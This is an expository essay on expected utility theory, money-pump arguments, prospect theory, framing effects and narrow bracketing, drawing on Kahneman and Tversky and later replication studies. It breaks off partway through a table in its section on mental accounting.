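# How prospect theory and cognitive biases make human choices exploitable, and how coherent humans are

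## What coherence is and what it means to be exploited

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and much of philosophy, of how a person should choose when she is uncertain of the outcome. For each option, she multiplies the value to her of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. She then takes the option with the highest total. People often choose otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017), doubts about the theory as a description of behaviour date from the mid-twentieth century, and experiments in psychology and economics have added to them since the mid-1960s. The best-known rival description is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979.

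Many of these departures are regular, so a shop, a casino or a government that knows about them can arrange its offers accordingly. People may then pay more, or choose worse, than they otherwise would. Whether this makes them irrational is a separate question that depends on what "coherent" and "exploited" mean, and writers often use both words loosely.

### Preferences, gambles and the four axioms

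The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines preferring A to B as taking A to be more desirable, or more worth choosing, than B. A person who finds the two equally desirable is indifferent between them. *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) recommends treating a preference as a disposition that a person has over a period of time, and each choice as evidence of it. On this view, someone who picks tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday has not necessarily contradicted herself, since she may have changed her mind.

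A gamble is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Take a bet that Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, uses as an illustration: a fair coin pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Its expected value in money is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = £3. Expected utility has the same form, but utilities take the place of pounds, a utility being a number for how desirable the person finds an outcome:

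EU(gamble) = p₁ × u(outcome 1) + p₂ × u(outcome 2) + …

A person's utilities come from her preferences. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the odds until she finds the two equally good. If that happens at a three-in-four chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The end points are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale, so we can't use these numbers to compare her enjoyment of Bangkok with another traveller's.

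All this assumes that a person ranks gambles by their expected utility in the first place. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed which preferences allow that assumption. Their conditions, the axioms, are these:

- Completeness: for any two options, she prefers one of them or is indifferent. A diner offered soup or salad wants one more than the other, or does not mind which.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C. Someone who would rather cycle than take the bus, and rather take the bus than walk, would rather cycle than walk.
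- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. A pedestrian who crosses the road for a dropped ten-dollar bill accepts a minute chance of death for a small gain.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble that contains A to the same gamble with B in A's place. Someone who prefers coffee to tea should prefer a voucher for coffee on heads and nothing on tails to a voucher for tea on heads and nothing on tails.

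Each of the four axioms can be disputed. A sensible person might be unable to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and this would violate completeness. Many people say that no chance of death, however small, is worth ten dollars, which would violate continuity, though they accept a small chance of death when they cross the road. In the 1950s, the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people violate independence and see nothing wrong with having done so.

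Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences over gambles meet all four axioms, she ranks gambles by their expected utility under some utility function. Conversely, anyone who ranks gambles this way meets the axioms. Decision theorists call such a result a representation theorem. In 1954, Leonard Savage proved a related one for the more common situation in which the probabilities aren't given. From a longer list of axioms, he derived both a utility function, which represents the person's desires, and a single set of probabilities, which represents her beliefs. A person is coherent, then, if one utility function and one set of probabilities can represent her preferences and beliefs.

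This claim is about how she behaves and doesn't require her to calculate anything. Bales points out that one can say an agent acts as if it maximised expected utility without taking a position on what goes on inside it. The derived numbers may even differ from what the person really believes and wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* concede this possibility but lean towards the more natural reading, that they match. Coherence also puts little limit on what people want, since someone who values bottle caps above food can meet every axiom.

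### The money pump

The usual argument for transitivity is that a person who breaks it can lose money for nothing. Suppose a man prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. He holds A, and he will pay a dollar to swap what he holds for something he prefers.

| Swap | He gives up | He receives | Why he agrees | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and $1 | C | He prefers C to A | $1 |
| 2 | C and $1 | B | He prefers B to C | $2 |
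| 3 | B and $1 | A | He prefers A to B | $3 |

He is back where he began but three dollars poorer, and the trader can start again. If he had refused every offer, he would still have A and the three dollars. His series of swaps is therefore a dominated choice, which means that an available alternative is better in at least one case and worse in none. It is also a sure loss, because he ends up poorer whatever happens.

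Davidson and colleagues published the first example of this kind, and credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. Their Mr. S. can choose among three posts: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500, or assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers the more prestigious of any two neighbouring ranks, because the difference in pay is small, but he prefers assistant professor to full professor for the money. A department head moves him from assistant to associate for $25, then to full professor for another $25, and finally offers to make him an assistant professor again for a further payment. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, traces the argument to this passage. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, doubts that Davidson and colleagues meant to show a man paying for what he could have kept. Their stated complaint was that Mr. S. cannot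 choose rationally, since whichever post he takes, he prefers another. Other writers introduced the name "money pump" ten years later.

Gustafsson acknowledges that the pump is not very convincing as it stands. If the man does not know which offers are coming, losing to a trader who does know doesn't show that he is irrational. If he does know, he can see that once he holds B he will pay to get A back, so accepting the second swap would leave him with A and less money. He prefers C to that, so he takes the first swap, refuses the second, and keeps C.

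The trader can exploit him even if he foresees every offer, by changing their order. The trader first offers to let him keep A for a dollar. If he refuses, he may swap A for B, and if he refuses that too, he may swap A for C. Accepting any of these offers ends the dealing. Reasoning backwards, he sees that at the last step he would take C over A. At the middle step he would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B. So at the first step he is choosing between B and A less a dollar. He prefers A less a dollar, so he pays to keep what he already had.

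Some philosophers, including Edward McClennen, reply that a person can resolve to refuse every offer and stick to the resolution. Gustafsson answers that at the last step the man would be acting against his own preference for C, and that if he changes his preferences to escape, the original ones were at fault. This answer assumes that only the options still open should guide a choice, which seems right, though not everyone accepts it. It also requires a limit on what counts as a different outcome. If "A minus a dollar, when I could have kept A for free" is a separate outcome that the man may dislike as much as he pleases, then no series of choices could be incoherent.

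Gustafsson also constructs money pumps for independence and completeness, though the one for completeness is less forceful. A woman who cannot rank a post in law against a post in music might swap the first for the second, and later swap back for the law post at slightly lower pay. Her preferences allow these swaps but don't require them, so it takes further principles to show that she is irrational. There is no strict money pump for continuity. Someone who violates it will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of some outcome, and the same penny to remove a 0.1% risk or any smaller one. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation, because the person does get something for the penny. So a sure loss is good evidence of incoherence, but a person can violate an axiom without ever being open to a sure loss.

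### Sure loss, average loss and steering

People also speak of exploitation when there is no money pump. In many of these cases, someone only loses money in expectation, which we can call an average loss. For example, a homeowner has $160,000 in total, including a $150,000 house that has a 1% chance of being destroyed by fire this year. Her expected loss without insurance is $1,500. She buys fire insurance for $2,000 a year, so on average she pays $500 a year more than she gets back.

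Suppose that her utility is the square root of her wealth, so that each extra dollar matters a little less to her than the one before. Without insurance, her expected utility is 0.99 × √160,000 + 0.01 × √10,000 = 396 + 1 = 397. With insurance, she has $158,000 whatever happens, which gives her a utility of about 397.5. Buying therefore gives her higher expected utility, and would do so at any premium up to about $2,390. The insurer profits, but she has made no mistake. She is coherent because one utility function and one set of probabilities represent everything she does here. Her purchase is also not dominated, because it leaves her $148,000 better off if the house burns down.

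Her dislike of risk is mild enough for a curved utility function to express. Other kinds of risk aversion may not be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to the claim that expected utility theory covers all rational preferences. Ordinary insurance buying doesn't raise this challenge.

Of the things people call exploitation, only a sure loss shows that a person is incoherent. An average loss can come from a mistake, but an observer who sees only the choice can't tell. If the same woman had paid $3,000 for her policy, she would have chosen badly by her own standards, but a person who disliked risk more would have been right to pay it. A sure loss can't be explained by different tastes in this way. No utilities can represent the preferences of the man with the cycle, because A would need a higher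 utility than B, B than C, and C than A. No beliefs about the future can justify his choices either, since he is worse off in every future. Even so, concluding that he is incoherent assumes that his preferences stayed the same throughout, that he knew what was coming, and that he would rather have the money than not.

In steering, one party gets another to make the choice that suits the first party by changing how the options are described, their order or the feedback, without changing what the options are worth. For example, suppose one of two phone contracts costs $5 a month more over two years and comes with a better phone. A customer takes the more expensive contract when the clerk says "only five dollars a month more", and the cheaper one when he says "$120 more in total". The clerk earns a commission on the more expensive contract, so he uses the first description. If she would have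 chosen the cheaper contract after hearing both descriptions, he has harmed her. But she hasn't suffered a sure loss, because she got a better phone.

Her two dispositions do conflict. The encyclopedia.com article *Decision Theory* defines frame invariance as the principle that the description of an act's consequences should not affect how the act is evaluated, and lists it among the assumptions common to all versions of the theory. A clerk could turn the conflict into a money pump by selling her the more expensive contract under one description, charging a fee to take it back under the other, and repeating. But he has no reason to, since a single sale gets him what he wants. Steering can also work on someone whose preferences are fully coherent. A buyer who sees only the favourable reviews, and has no reason to suspect that they were selected, may update her beliefs correctly and still choose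 the wrong product. To say that steering has harmed someone, we therefore need a view of what she would have chosen under better conditions, and we can't always infer that from her actual choices.

### Bias and noise

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a stated norm. The insured homeowner departs systematically from the norm of maximising expected money but not from the norm of maximising expected utility, so whether she is biased depends on which norm is used.

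Random error, or noise, is also a departure from a norm, but it has no consistent direction. Suppose two people would each value a concert ticket at $30 on careful reflection. On four occasions, the first bids $24, $37, $28 and $31, an average of $30, and the second bids $39, $42, $38 and $41, an average of $40. A seller who has to set one price before seeing the bids can ask $38 and sell to the second person every time, but never to the first. Noise can be exploited too, since a dealer who could wait for each bid might buy from the first person at $24 and sell back to him at $37. But the dealer has to see each error before he can use it, while the seller can plan around a bias in advance.

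Random choices can also look incoherent. If someone hardly cares about the difference between A, B and C, she might choose within each of the three pairs by tossing a coin. Two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles, so one time in four she will look like Mr. S., even though she has no stable preference for a trader to exploit. A single cycle is therefore weak evidence of cyclic preferences, but the evidence is much stronger if the same cycle appears in the same direction each time the person is asked.

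## Prospect theory: how people value gains, losses and chances

In expected utility theory, cutting a chance from 100% to 25% removes three-quarters of its weight, and so does cutting it from 80% to 20%. People treat the cut from certainty as larger. Allais described a similar inconsistency in 1953, with prizes in the millions. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky tested a version with smaller prizes on 72 people, and a simpler pair of choices on 95. The respondents were students and university teachers, and the money was imaginary. The amounts are in Israeli pounds, and a typical family then took home about 3,000 a month.

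### Choices that no utility function fits

| Choice | Safer option | Share | Riskier option | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allais pair, full | 2,400 for certain | 82% | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing | 18% |
| Allais pair, reduced | 34% chance of 2,400 | 17% | 33% chance of 2,500 | 83% |
| Common-ratio pair, full | 3,000 for certain | 80% | 80% chance of 4,000 | 20% |
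| Common-ratio pair, reduced | 25% chance of 3,000 | 35% | 20% chance of 4,000 | 65% |

The reduced Allais choice is the full one with a 66% chance of 2,400 removed from both options. Removing the same thing from both shouldn't change which is better, yet 61% of respondents chose the certain 2,400 in the full choice and the chance of 2,500 in the reduced one. In the common-ratio pair, both chances of winning are cut to a quarter, and more than half of the respondents gave conflicting answers.

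No utility function can produce the majority's answers. If we take winning nothing as the zero of the scale, so that u(0) = 0, the common-ratio choices require:

- Full: u(3,000) > 0.80 × u(4,000)
- Reduced: 0.20 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000), or, multiplying by four, 0.80 × u(4,000) > u(3,000)

These requirements contradict each other whatever the two utilities are, so even a strong dislike of risk can't reconcile them. The Allais pair contains the same kind of contradiction, because the full choice requires 0.34 × u(2,400) > 0.33 × u(2,500) and the reduced choice requires the opposite.

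These choices violate the independence axiom. A 20% chance of 4,000 is the same as a 25% chance of playing the 80% gamble, and a 25% chance of 3,000 is the same as a 25% chance of receiving the sure 3,000. Someone who prefers the sure 3,000 to the gamble should therefore also prefer a 25% chance of the sure 3,000 to a 25% chance of the gamble.

Certainty explains only part of this. When Kahneman and Tversky offered a 90% chance of 3,000 or a 45% chance of 6,000, 86% of respondents chose the chance at 3,000. When the chances were 0.2% and 0.1%, 73% chose the chance at 6,000. Neither choice included a certain gain, and in both, the smaller prize was twice as likely as the larger one.

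Professionals make these choices too. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) gave 156 money managers an Allais pair in which the prizes depended on the next day's movement of the Dow Jones index, without stating any probabilities. Of the managers, 53% took a certain $25,000 over a bet that could pay $75,000 or nothing, but took the bet when an identical $25,000 payment, due under the same index movement, was removed from both options.

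### The theory in full

Prospect theory changes the expected utility formula in two places. People value gains and losses from a reference point instead of their total wealth, and they multiply each value by a decision weight instead of the probability itself.

Some of the evidence for reference points comes from two questions that Kahneman and Tversky put to separate groups. One group imagined that they had received 1,000 and could choose between gaining another 500 for certain and an even chance of gaining another 1,000; 84% took the sure gain. The other group imagined that they had received 2,000 and had to choose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000; 69% took the gamble. Including the initial amount, both groups were choosing between 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Evidently the respondents ignored the initial amount and considered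 only the gain or loss that followed.

The reference point is usually what a person has now, but her expectations and the wording of the offer can change it. The theory therefore has two stages. She first interprets the options, including what counts as a gain or a loss, and then evaluates them based on that interpretation. The theory's formulas cover only the second stage, and Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that no formal theory of the first exists.

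The 1992 value function, with x as the gain or loss, is:

- For gains: v(x) = x^0.88
- For losses: v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88

Because the exponent is below 1, each extra unit adds less value than the one before. A gain of 100 has a value of 57.5 and a gain of 200 has a value of 105.9, so the second hundred adds only 48.4. The same holds for losses. The factor 2.25, called lambda, measures loss aversion, so a loss of 100 weighs 2.25 times as much as a gain of 100.

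The weighting function turns a probability p into a weight:

w(p) = p^c ÷ (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c), with c = 0.61 for gains and c = 0.69 for losses

| Probability | Weight for a gain | Weight for a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.055 | 0.040 |
| 5% | 0.132 | 0.111 |
| 50% | 0.421 | 0.454 |
| 95% | 0.793 | 0.850 |
| 99% | 0.912 | 0.945 |

People give small chances more weight than they should and large chances less. A change in probability near 0% or 100% therefore matters more to them than an equal change in the middle.

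For a gamble with at most one gain and one loss, she multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. When there are several gains, the weight of each is w(the chance of doing at least that well) minus w(the chance of doing better). If a gamble has a 25% chance of paying 150 and otherwise pays 50, the 150 gets a weight of w(0.25) = 0.29 and the 50 gets the remaining 0.71. For losses, the rule uses the chance of doing at least that badly and the chance of doing worse.

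The 1979 version had no such rule and weighted each probability separately, which can give a worse gamble a higher value. For example, a raffle with ten prizes of 90, 91 and so on up to 99, each with a 1% chance, is worse than a 10% chance of 100, since the overall chance of a prize is the same and every prize is smaller. But ten separate weights of 0.055 add up to 0.55, while a single 10% chance has a weight of 0.19, so the raffle would be valued at nearly three times as much. Kahneman and Tversky avoided this by assuming that people notice and discard obviously inferior options before they evaluate anything. Under the 1992 rule, the ten weights add up to exactly w(0.10), the weight of the single 10% chance, so the raffle is valued less.

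We can check the theory against the common-ratio pair. An 80% chance has a weight of 0.61, so moving from certainty to 80% reduces the weight by 39%. Moving from 25% to 20% is the same proportional cut in probability, but it reduces the weight only from 0.29 to 0.26, or about 10%. A prize of 4,000 has a value 29% higher than a prize of 3,000, which is too little to make up for the 39% reduction but more than enough to make up for the 10% one. The theory therefore predicts that people will prefer the 3,000 in the first choice and the 4,000 in the second.

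### The fourfold pattern

Tversky and Kahneman estimated these parameters from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, fitting the formulas to each student separately and taking the medians. In three one-hour sessions, each student made many choices between gambles and sure amounts. These choices bracket each gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount the student finds as good as the gamble. The table gives the median certainty equivalents for gambles on 100, next to the values the formulas give for someone with the median parameters.

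| Gamble | Average outcome | Median certainty equivalent | From the formulas | Attitude to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning 100 | 5 | 14 | 10 | Seeks it |
| 95% chance of winning 100 | 95 | 78 | 77 | Avoids it |
| 5% chance of losing 100 | −5 | −8 | −8 | Avoids it |
| 95% chance of losing 100 | −95 | −84 | −83 | Seeks it |

People overpay for a small chance of a gain and accept too little in place of a likely one. They also overpay to remove a small risk of a loss, yet they gamble when a loss is likely. These four tendencies are called the fourfold pattern. The value function and the weighting function have the same effect on risk-taking when the probability is high and opposite effects when it is low, where the weighting function's effect is usually stronger.

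The pattern held for 22 of the 25 students individually, but the students' answers were noisy. When they valued the same gambles again in a later session, the correlation between their two sets of answers averaged only 0.55. The formulas are also only approximate. To accept an even chance of losing 100, the median student wanted an even chance of winning 202, but the formulas with the median parameters give about 274.

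The students received $25 whatever they chose, but Tversky and Kahneman also cite experiments with real stakes, which Kachelmeier and Shehata ran at Beijing University. Students in the best-paid condition earned about three times their normal monthly income in one session, and they valued a 5% chance of a prize at three times the gamble's average return. They showed little risk aversion when a gain was likely, though, perhaps because they stated selling prices, which tend to be higher than the values implied by people's choices.

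### The replication in 19 countries

The 1979 samples were small by current standards. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri et al., 2020) repeated 17 of the original 20 questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, changing only the currencies and amounts. With all countries combined, the original results replicated for 94% of the questions. The theory rests on 13 contrasts between pairs of questions, and 12 of these also replicated.

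Most of the effects were smaller than in 1979. In the reduced common-ratio choice, for instance, 51% of respondents took the 20% chance of 4,000, compared with 65% in the original study. The shift between the full and reduced choices still appeared in every country. The least reliable finding was that attitudes to risk reverse when gains become losses, which held in 73% of the comparisons across questions and countries.

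Prospect theory could fit 91% of the pairs of answers, and expected utility theory about 44%. This comparison favors prospect theory, because any answers that fit expected utility also fit some version of prospect theory. A fairer figure is the 47% that only prospect theory could fit. Respondents varied widely, and most commonly a person gave answers that only prospect theory could fit on five of the 13 contrasts. The theory describes the behavior of a crowd well, which is all a seller dealing with a crowd needs, but it is a weaker guide to any one person.

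### What the formulas are worth to a seller

Suppose that someone with the median parameters considers a 50/50 bet to win 150 or lose 100. On average, the bet earns her 25. A gain of 150 has a value of 82.2 and a loss of 100 has a value of −129.5, so the value of the bet is:

0.421 × 82.2 − 0.454 × 129.5 = 34.6 − 58.8 = −24.2

She refuses the bet because of loss aversion. With a lambda of 1, its value would be about +8.5, and she would accept it at any lambda below about 1.3. Estimates of lambda vary widely.

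A ticket with a 1% chance of winning 100 has a value to her of 0.0553 × 57.5 = 3.18. A sure gain of 3.18^(1/0.88), or about 3.72, has the same value. The ticket pays only 1 on average, so if a seller can get 3.72 for it, he makes an average profit of 2.72.

A 1% risk of losing 100 has a value of −0.0397 × 129.5 = −5.14. A sure loss of 2.55 is equally bad, so she will pay up to 2.55 for insurance that costs the insurer 1 on average, giving him an average profit of up to 1.55. An ordinary dislike of risk can't explain why she would pay so much, because the homeowner with $160,000 and square-root utility would pay less than a tenth of a cent above $1 to remove this risk. It also can't explain why she would buy the ticket.

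The most she will pay depends on whether she counts the price as a loss. The figure of 3.72 is a sure gain that she would give up for the ticket, as when a shopkeeper offers her a scratch card in place of a small refund she wasn't expecting. If she pays from her own pocket and counts the price as a loss, the ticket gives her a 99% chance of losing the price and a 1% chance of winning 100 less the price. Loss aversion then lowers the most she will pay to about 1.56. The seller still makes 0.56 on average at that price, but he would make much more if the price didn't feel like a loss. Insurance doesn't raise this problem, because the premium and the damage are both losses and lambda cancels out.

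These two examples apply the formulas outside the range where they are most trustworthy. Tversky and Kahneman vouch for the weighting function only for chances between 5% and 95%, and warn that people may either greatly overweight a very small chance or ignore it. Their data at 1% are rough, but also suggest overweighting. The median student valued a 1% chance of winning 200 at 10, and a 1% chance of winning 400 at 12, though the average returns are only 2 and 4. The same student considered a 1% risk of losing 200 as bad as a sure loss of 3, and a 1% risk of losing 400 as bad as a sure loss of 14.

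In both cases the buyer loses money only on average, since one ticket in a hundred wins and the insurance pays out if the damage occurs.

### Where a sure loss can come from

As long as this person's reference point stays fixed, a trader can't lead her through a cycle of swaps like the one that cost the man with A, B and C three dollars. The 1992 formulas give every gamble a single number, and she takes the gamble with the higher number. Her ranking is complete and transitive because numbers can always be put in order. It also respects dominance, because a dominated gamble always gets the lower number. In the appendix to their paper, Tversky and Kahneman assume these three properties, along with continuity.

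She breaks only one of the four axioms, independence, and she still satisfies it for gambles in which the possible cases have the same order from best to worst outcome. Allais thought such preferences reasonable, and no single choice of this kind guarantees that she ends up worse off.

To impose a sure loss on her, a trader must move her reference point, describe her options differently or spread the trades over time. The first is the easiest to show with numbers. Suppose she holds a ticket that pays 1,000 or 2,000 on a coin toss, and she regards the first 1,000 as already hers. She then sees the toss as an even chance of gaining 1,000, which by the formulas is worth the same to her as a sure gain of 374. The trader offers to swap the ticket for a certain 1,500, for a fee of 50. She accepts, because after the fee she has a sure gain of 450.

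He then persuades her to think of the 2,000 as hers. Her certain 1,500 now looks like a loss of 500, and an even chance of losing 1,000 seems less bad, even with another fee of 50. She buys the toss back. She now has what she started with, less 100, and the trader can begin again. She chose as the formulas require at each step, so the problem is the change of reference point. Real people might well notice this. Kahneman and Tversky expected people to correct such inconsistencies once they saw them, but expected the inconsistencies to persist where people had no opportunity to see them.

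Timing can also reverse the choice of someone whose preferences violate independence. Kahneman and Tversky described a game with a 75% chance of ending at once with nothing. Players who got through would receive either 3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000, and they had to choose before the game began. Over both stages, the options are a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, as in the reduced common-ratio choice. But 78% of the 141 respondents chose the 3,000, as if they had already reached the second stage. Someone who judged the game by its overall odds would choose the chance of 4,000 at the start but prefer the certain 3,000 after getting through, and a trader could charge her to switch.

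Rewording a choice can even lead people to choose a dominated option. The 1979 theory allowed for this, since people who failed to notice that one option was inferior would evaluate it with weights that might favour it. Tversky and Kahneman accept that the 1992 version, which builds in respect for dominance, can't explain cases in which people choose the worse of two options because the wording hides the comparison between them.

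## Framing: different choices from the same options

The phone customer who switched contracts when the clerk changed his description violated frame invariance, also called description invariance. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) require a person to choose the same way under any two descriptions that she would, on reflection, accept as describing the same problem. The condition applies even if she never stops to reflect.

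This requirement, invariance, is more basic than the four axioms because the axioms are about preferences between gambles. If someone prefers A to B under one wording and B to A under another, she has no single preference between them to which the axioms could apply. Theorists usually assume invariance without listing it. Many of them gave up independence in response to Allais, and some gave up transitivity, but Tversky and Kahneman knew of none who had given up invariance. They conclude that no single theory can both describe how people choose and prescribe how they should choose.

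People could satisfy invariance in either of two ways, but they do neither reliably. They could translate every description into one standard form before judging it, much as we see a white plate as round and white even from an angle in dim light. They could also value every gamble at its average payout, which is the same under any wording.

### The disease problem

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports the best-known test. Students had to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and choose between two programmes. Two groups read different versions of the problem.

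| Version | Sure programme | Share | Risky programme | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people will be saved | 72% | One-third chance that 600 are saved, two-thirds chance that nobody is | 28% |
| Deaths (155 people) | 400 people will die | 22% | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that 600 die | 78% |

The sure programme leaves 200 people alive and 400 dead in both versions. Describing the outcomes as lives saved sets the reference point at 600 deaths, so each survivor is a gain, while describing them as deaths sets it at zero deaths, so each death is a loss. Prospect theory predicts caution in the first case and risk-taking in the second, and the 1992 median parameters also predict the majority choice in both.

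Each student saw only one version, so no individual student gave contradictory answers. But if the two groups were alike, a gap of 50 percentage points means that at least half of the students would have chosen differently if they had seen the other version.

Framing affects doctors too. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study by McNeil and colleagues in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery killed 10 patients in 100 at the outset and radiation killed none, but more of the surgery patients were alive after five years. When the outcomes were presented as numbers of survivors, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% when they were presented as numbers of deaths. The difference was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients.

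The disease problem has replicated well, though the effect is smaller than in 1981. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, estimates it at about 0.6 standard deviations, roughly the difference between 36% and 64% of people choosing an option. The Many Labs replication project found 0.60, and a survey of over 100,000 people in 49 countries found 0.61 on a similar scale. When DeKay and colleagues varied the subject matter, amounts, probabilities and layout, the gap still averaged about 26 percentage points. Familiarity doesn't seem to reduce the effect. About a quarter of the Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in *Online panels in social science research* had seen the problem before, and this made no detectable difference.

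Other kinds of framing have mixed results. Health campaigns can stress the benefits of a check-up or the dangers of skipping it, but Kühberger reports that meta-analyses find this choice has very small effects, mostly not statistically significant. In a meta-analysis of food labelling, positive wording improved people's attitudes by 0.82 standard deviations, a larger effect than in the disease problem, but hardly changed what they intended to do (0.05). So a description that makes people like a product more may not make them buy it.

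### Two choices that add up to a worse one

The disease problem shows inconsistency, but neither answer is a mistake on its own. Another problem from the 1981 paper leads people to an outcome that nobody could want. The researchers asked 150 students to look at both of these decisions before making either:

- Decision 1: A, a sure gain of $240, or B, a 25% chance to gain $1,000 and otherwise nothing.
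- Decision 2: C, a sure loss of $750, or D, a 75% chance to lose $1,000 and otherwise nothing.

In the first decision 84% took A, and in the second 87% took D. Altogether 73% took both A and D, while 3% took B and C. The totals are:

| Combination | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | 240 − 0 = +$240 | 240 − 1,000 = −$760 |
| B and C | 1,000 − 750 = +$250 | 0 − 750 = −$750 |

B and C together offer the same chances as A and D, with $10 more in each column. When the researchers showed these totals to another 86 people, all of them chose B and C.

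If the outcomes of B and D depend on separate random draws, a person who chooses B and C could end up worse off than if she had chosen A and D. But anyone who cares only about the amounts and their probabilities should prefer B and C, whether or not she likes risk. The error comes from narrow bracketing, which means making each choice without considering the combined result.

A trader can turn this into a sure loss. Suppose a woman owes $750 and holds a ticket with a 25% chance of paying $1,000. He offers her $240 for the ticket, and she accepts. He then offers to pay her debt if she takes on a 75% chance of owing him $1,000, and she accepts again. He arranges for a single draw to settle both gambles, so that she owes him the $1,000 exactly when the ticket doesn't win. He pays out $240 + $750 = $990 and collects $1,000 whatever happens, either from the ticket or from her. She ends up $10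 poorer than if she had refused both offers. With separate draws he would make the $10 only on average, but she would still get nothing in return, whereas the homeowner who paid her insurer got rid of a risk.

The 1992 formulas explain only half of this result. With the median parameters, the values are:

- A: 240^0.88 = 124
- B: 0.291 × 1,000^0.88 = 127
- C: −2.25 × 750^0.88 = −762
- D: −0.626 × 2.25 × 1,000^0.88 = −615

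D scores much higher than C, and the students also strongly preferred it. But B scores slightly higher than A, although 84% chose A. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman said people chose A partly because they give moderate probabilities too little weight. The later weighting function instead gives a 25% chance of a gain too much weight, 0.29.

Someone with the median parameters can still be exploited, and she loses more. She values B the same as a sure gain of about $246, and D the same as a sure loss of about $588. So she would take a sure $250 over B, and D over a sure loss of $600. Together, these choices give her a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. The pair she turned down would have given her a 25% chance of gaining $400 and a 75% chance of losing $600, so she is $150 worse off either way.

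Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, proved that such a trap exists for almost everyone who brackets narrowly. B is the same gamble as D with $1,000 added to each outcome. If that addition changes how much a person would pay to avoid the risk, someone can set the two sure amounts so that she takes the safe option where it costs her more and refuses it where it costs her less. Swapping her choices would leave her with the same risk and more money. The exceptions are people whose attitude to a gamble never changes when the same sum is added to or taken from every outcome. Expected utility theory doesn't require this property, and the homeowner's square-root utility lacks it. A person can therefore meet all four axioms within each decision and still choose a dominated combination.

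Rabin and Weizsäcker also ran the original problem in a laboratory for real money, using pounds instead of dollars and dividing the amounts by 100. They told participants that both choices would count towards their payment. Choosing A and D together now cost participants 10 pence, and 28% did so. When the same small amounts were imaginary, 34% chose A and D. When the amounts were large and imaginary, about 60% did, both in the laboratory and in a representative survey of the US population. At small stakes, real money therefore made little difference. Neither Rabin and Weizsäcker nor Tversky and Kahneman paid people large sums.

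The 28% figure is hard to interpret alone, because people who tossed a coin for each decision would choose A and D 25% of the time. When the researchers offered the four combinations as a single choice, the share choosing A and D fell to zero in the laboratory and 6% in the survey. This is better evidence, because it shows that people were not choosing at random once they could see the totals. In Tversky and Kahneman's own paid version, with 126 people and one in ten playing for real money, 60% chose A and D and 6% chose B and C, far from the 25% expected by chance for each.

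Showing people the totals does not always stop them from choosing a dominated combination. In another of the survey's examples, half the respondents chose one when the decisions were separate, and 29% still did when they saw the combinations. Rabin and Weizsäcker say they cannot explain this.

Rabin and Weizsäcker estimate that people make about 89% of such decisions one at a time, and find no significant effect of education on dominated choices. The estimate assumes that everyone has the same attitude to risk and considers decisions either entirely separately or entirely together. A 2021 draft of *Revealing Choice Bracketing* avoids the first assumption by giving each person the same decision in different combinations. Across three experiments, it rejects fully broad bracketing, in which people consider all their decisions together, for 85% to 100% of subjects. Some of these people may combine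 their decisions partially, but Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that even a slight tendency to judge choices separately can produce a dominated pair. They do not estimate how often such pairs come up in ordinary life.

### Money in separate accounts

People also sort money and outcomes into separate accounts, such as "theatre" or "holidays", and judge each account on its own, a habit called mental accounting. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine arriving at a theatre to see a $10 play. Among those told they had lost a $10 note on the way, 88% said they would still buy a ticket. Among those told they had already bought a ticket and lost it, only 46% said they would buy another. Both groups are $10 poorer and have the same choice to make, but the second group seems to have charged both tickets to the play, bringing its cost to $20.

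The economist Richard Thaler built a wider theory, mental accounting, on results like this and reviewed them in 1999. In *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, Li and Feldman (2025) repeated 17 problems from his review with 1,007 Americans online, about 500 per problem, using methods they had registered in advance. Eleven problems replicated, three gave mixed results and three failed. The table shows some of the successes and all three failures.

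| Problem | Original | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a sure gain of $100 over an even chance of $200 | 72% | 84% |
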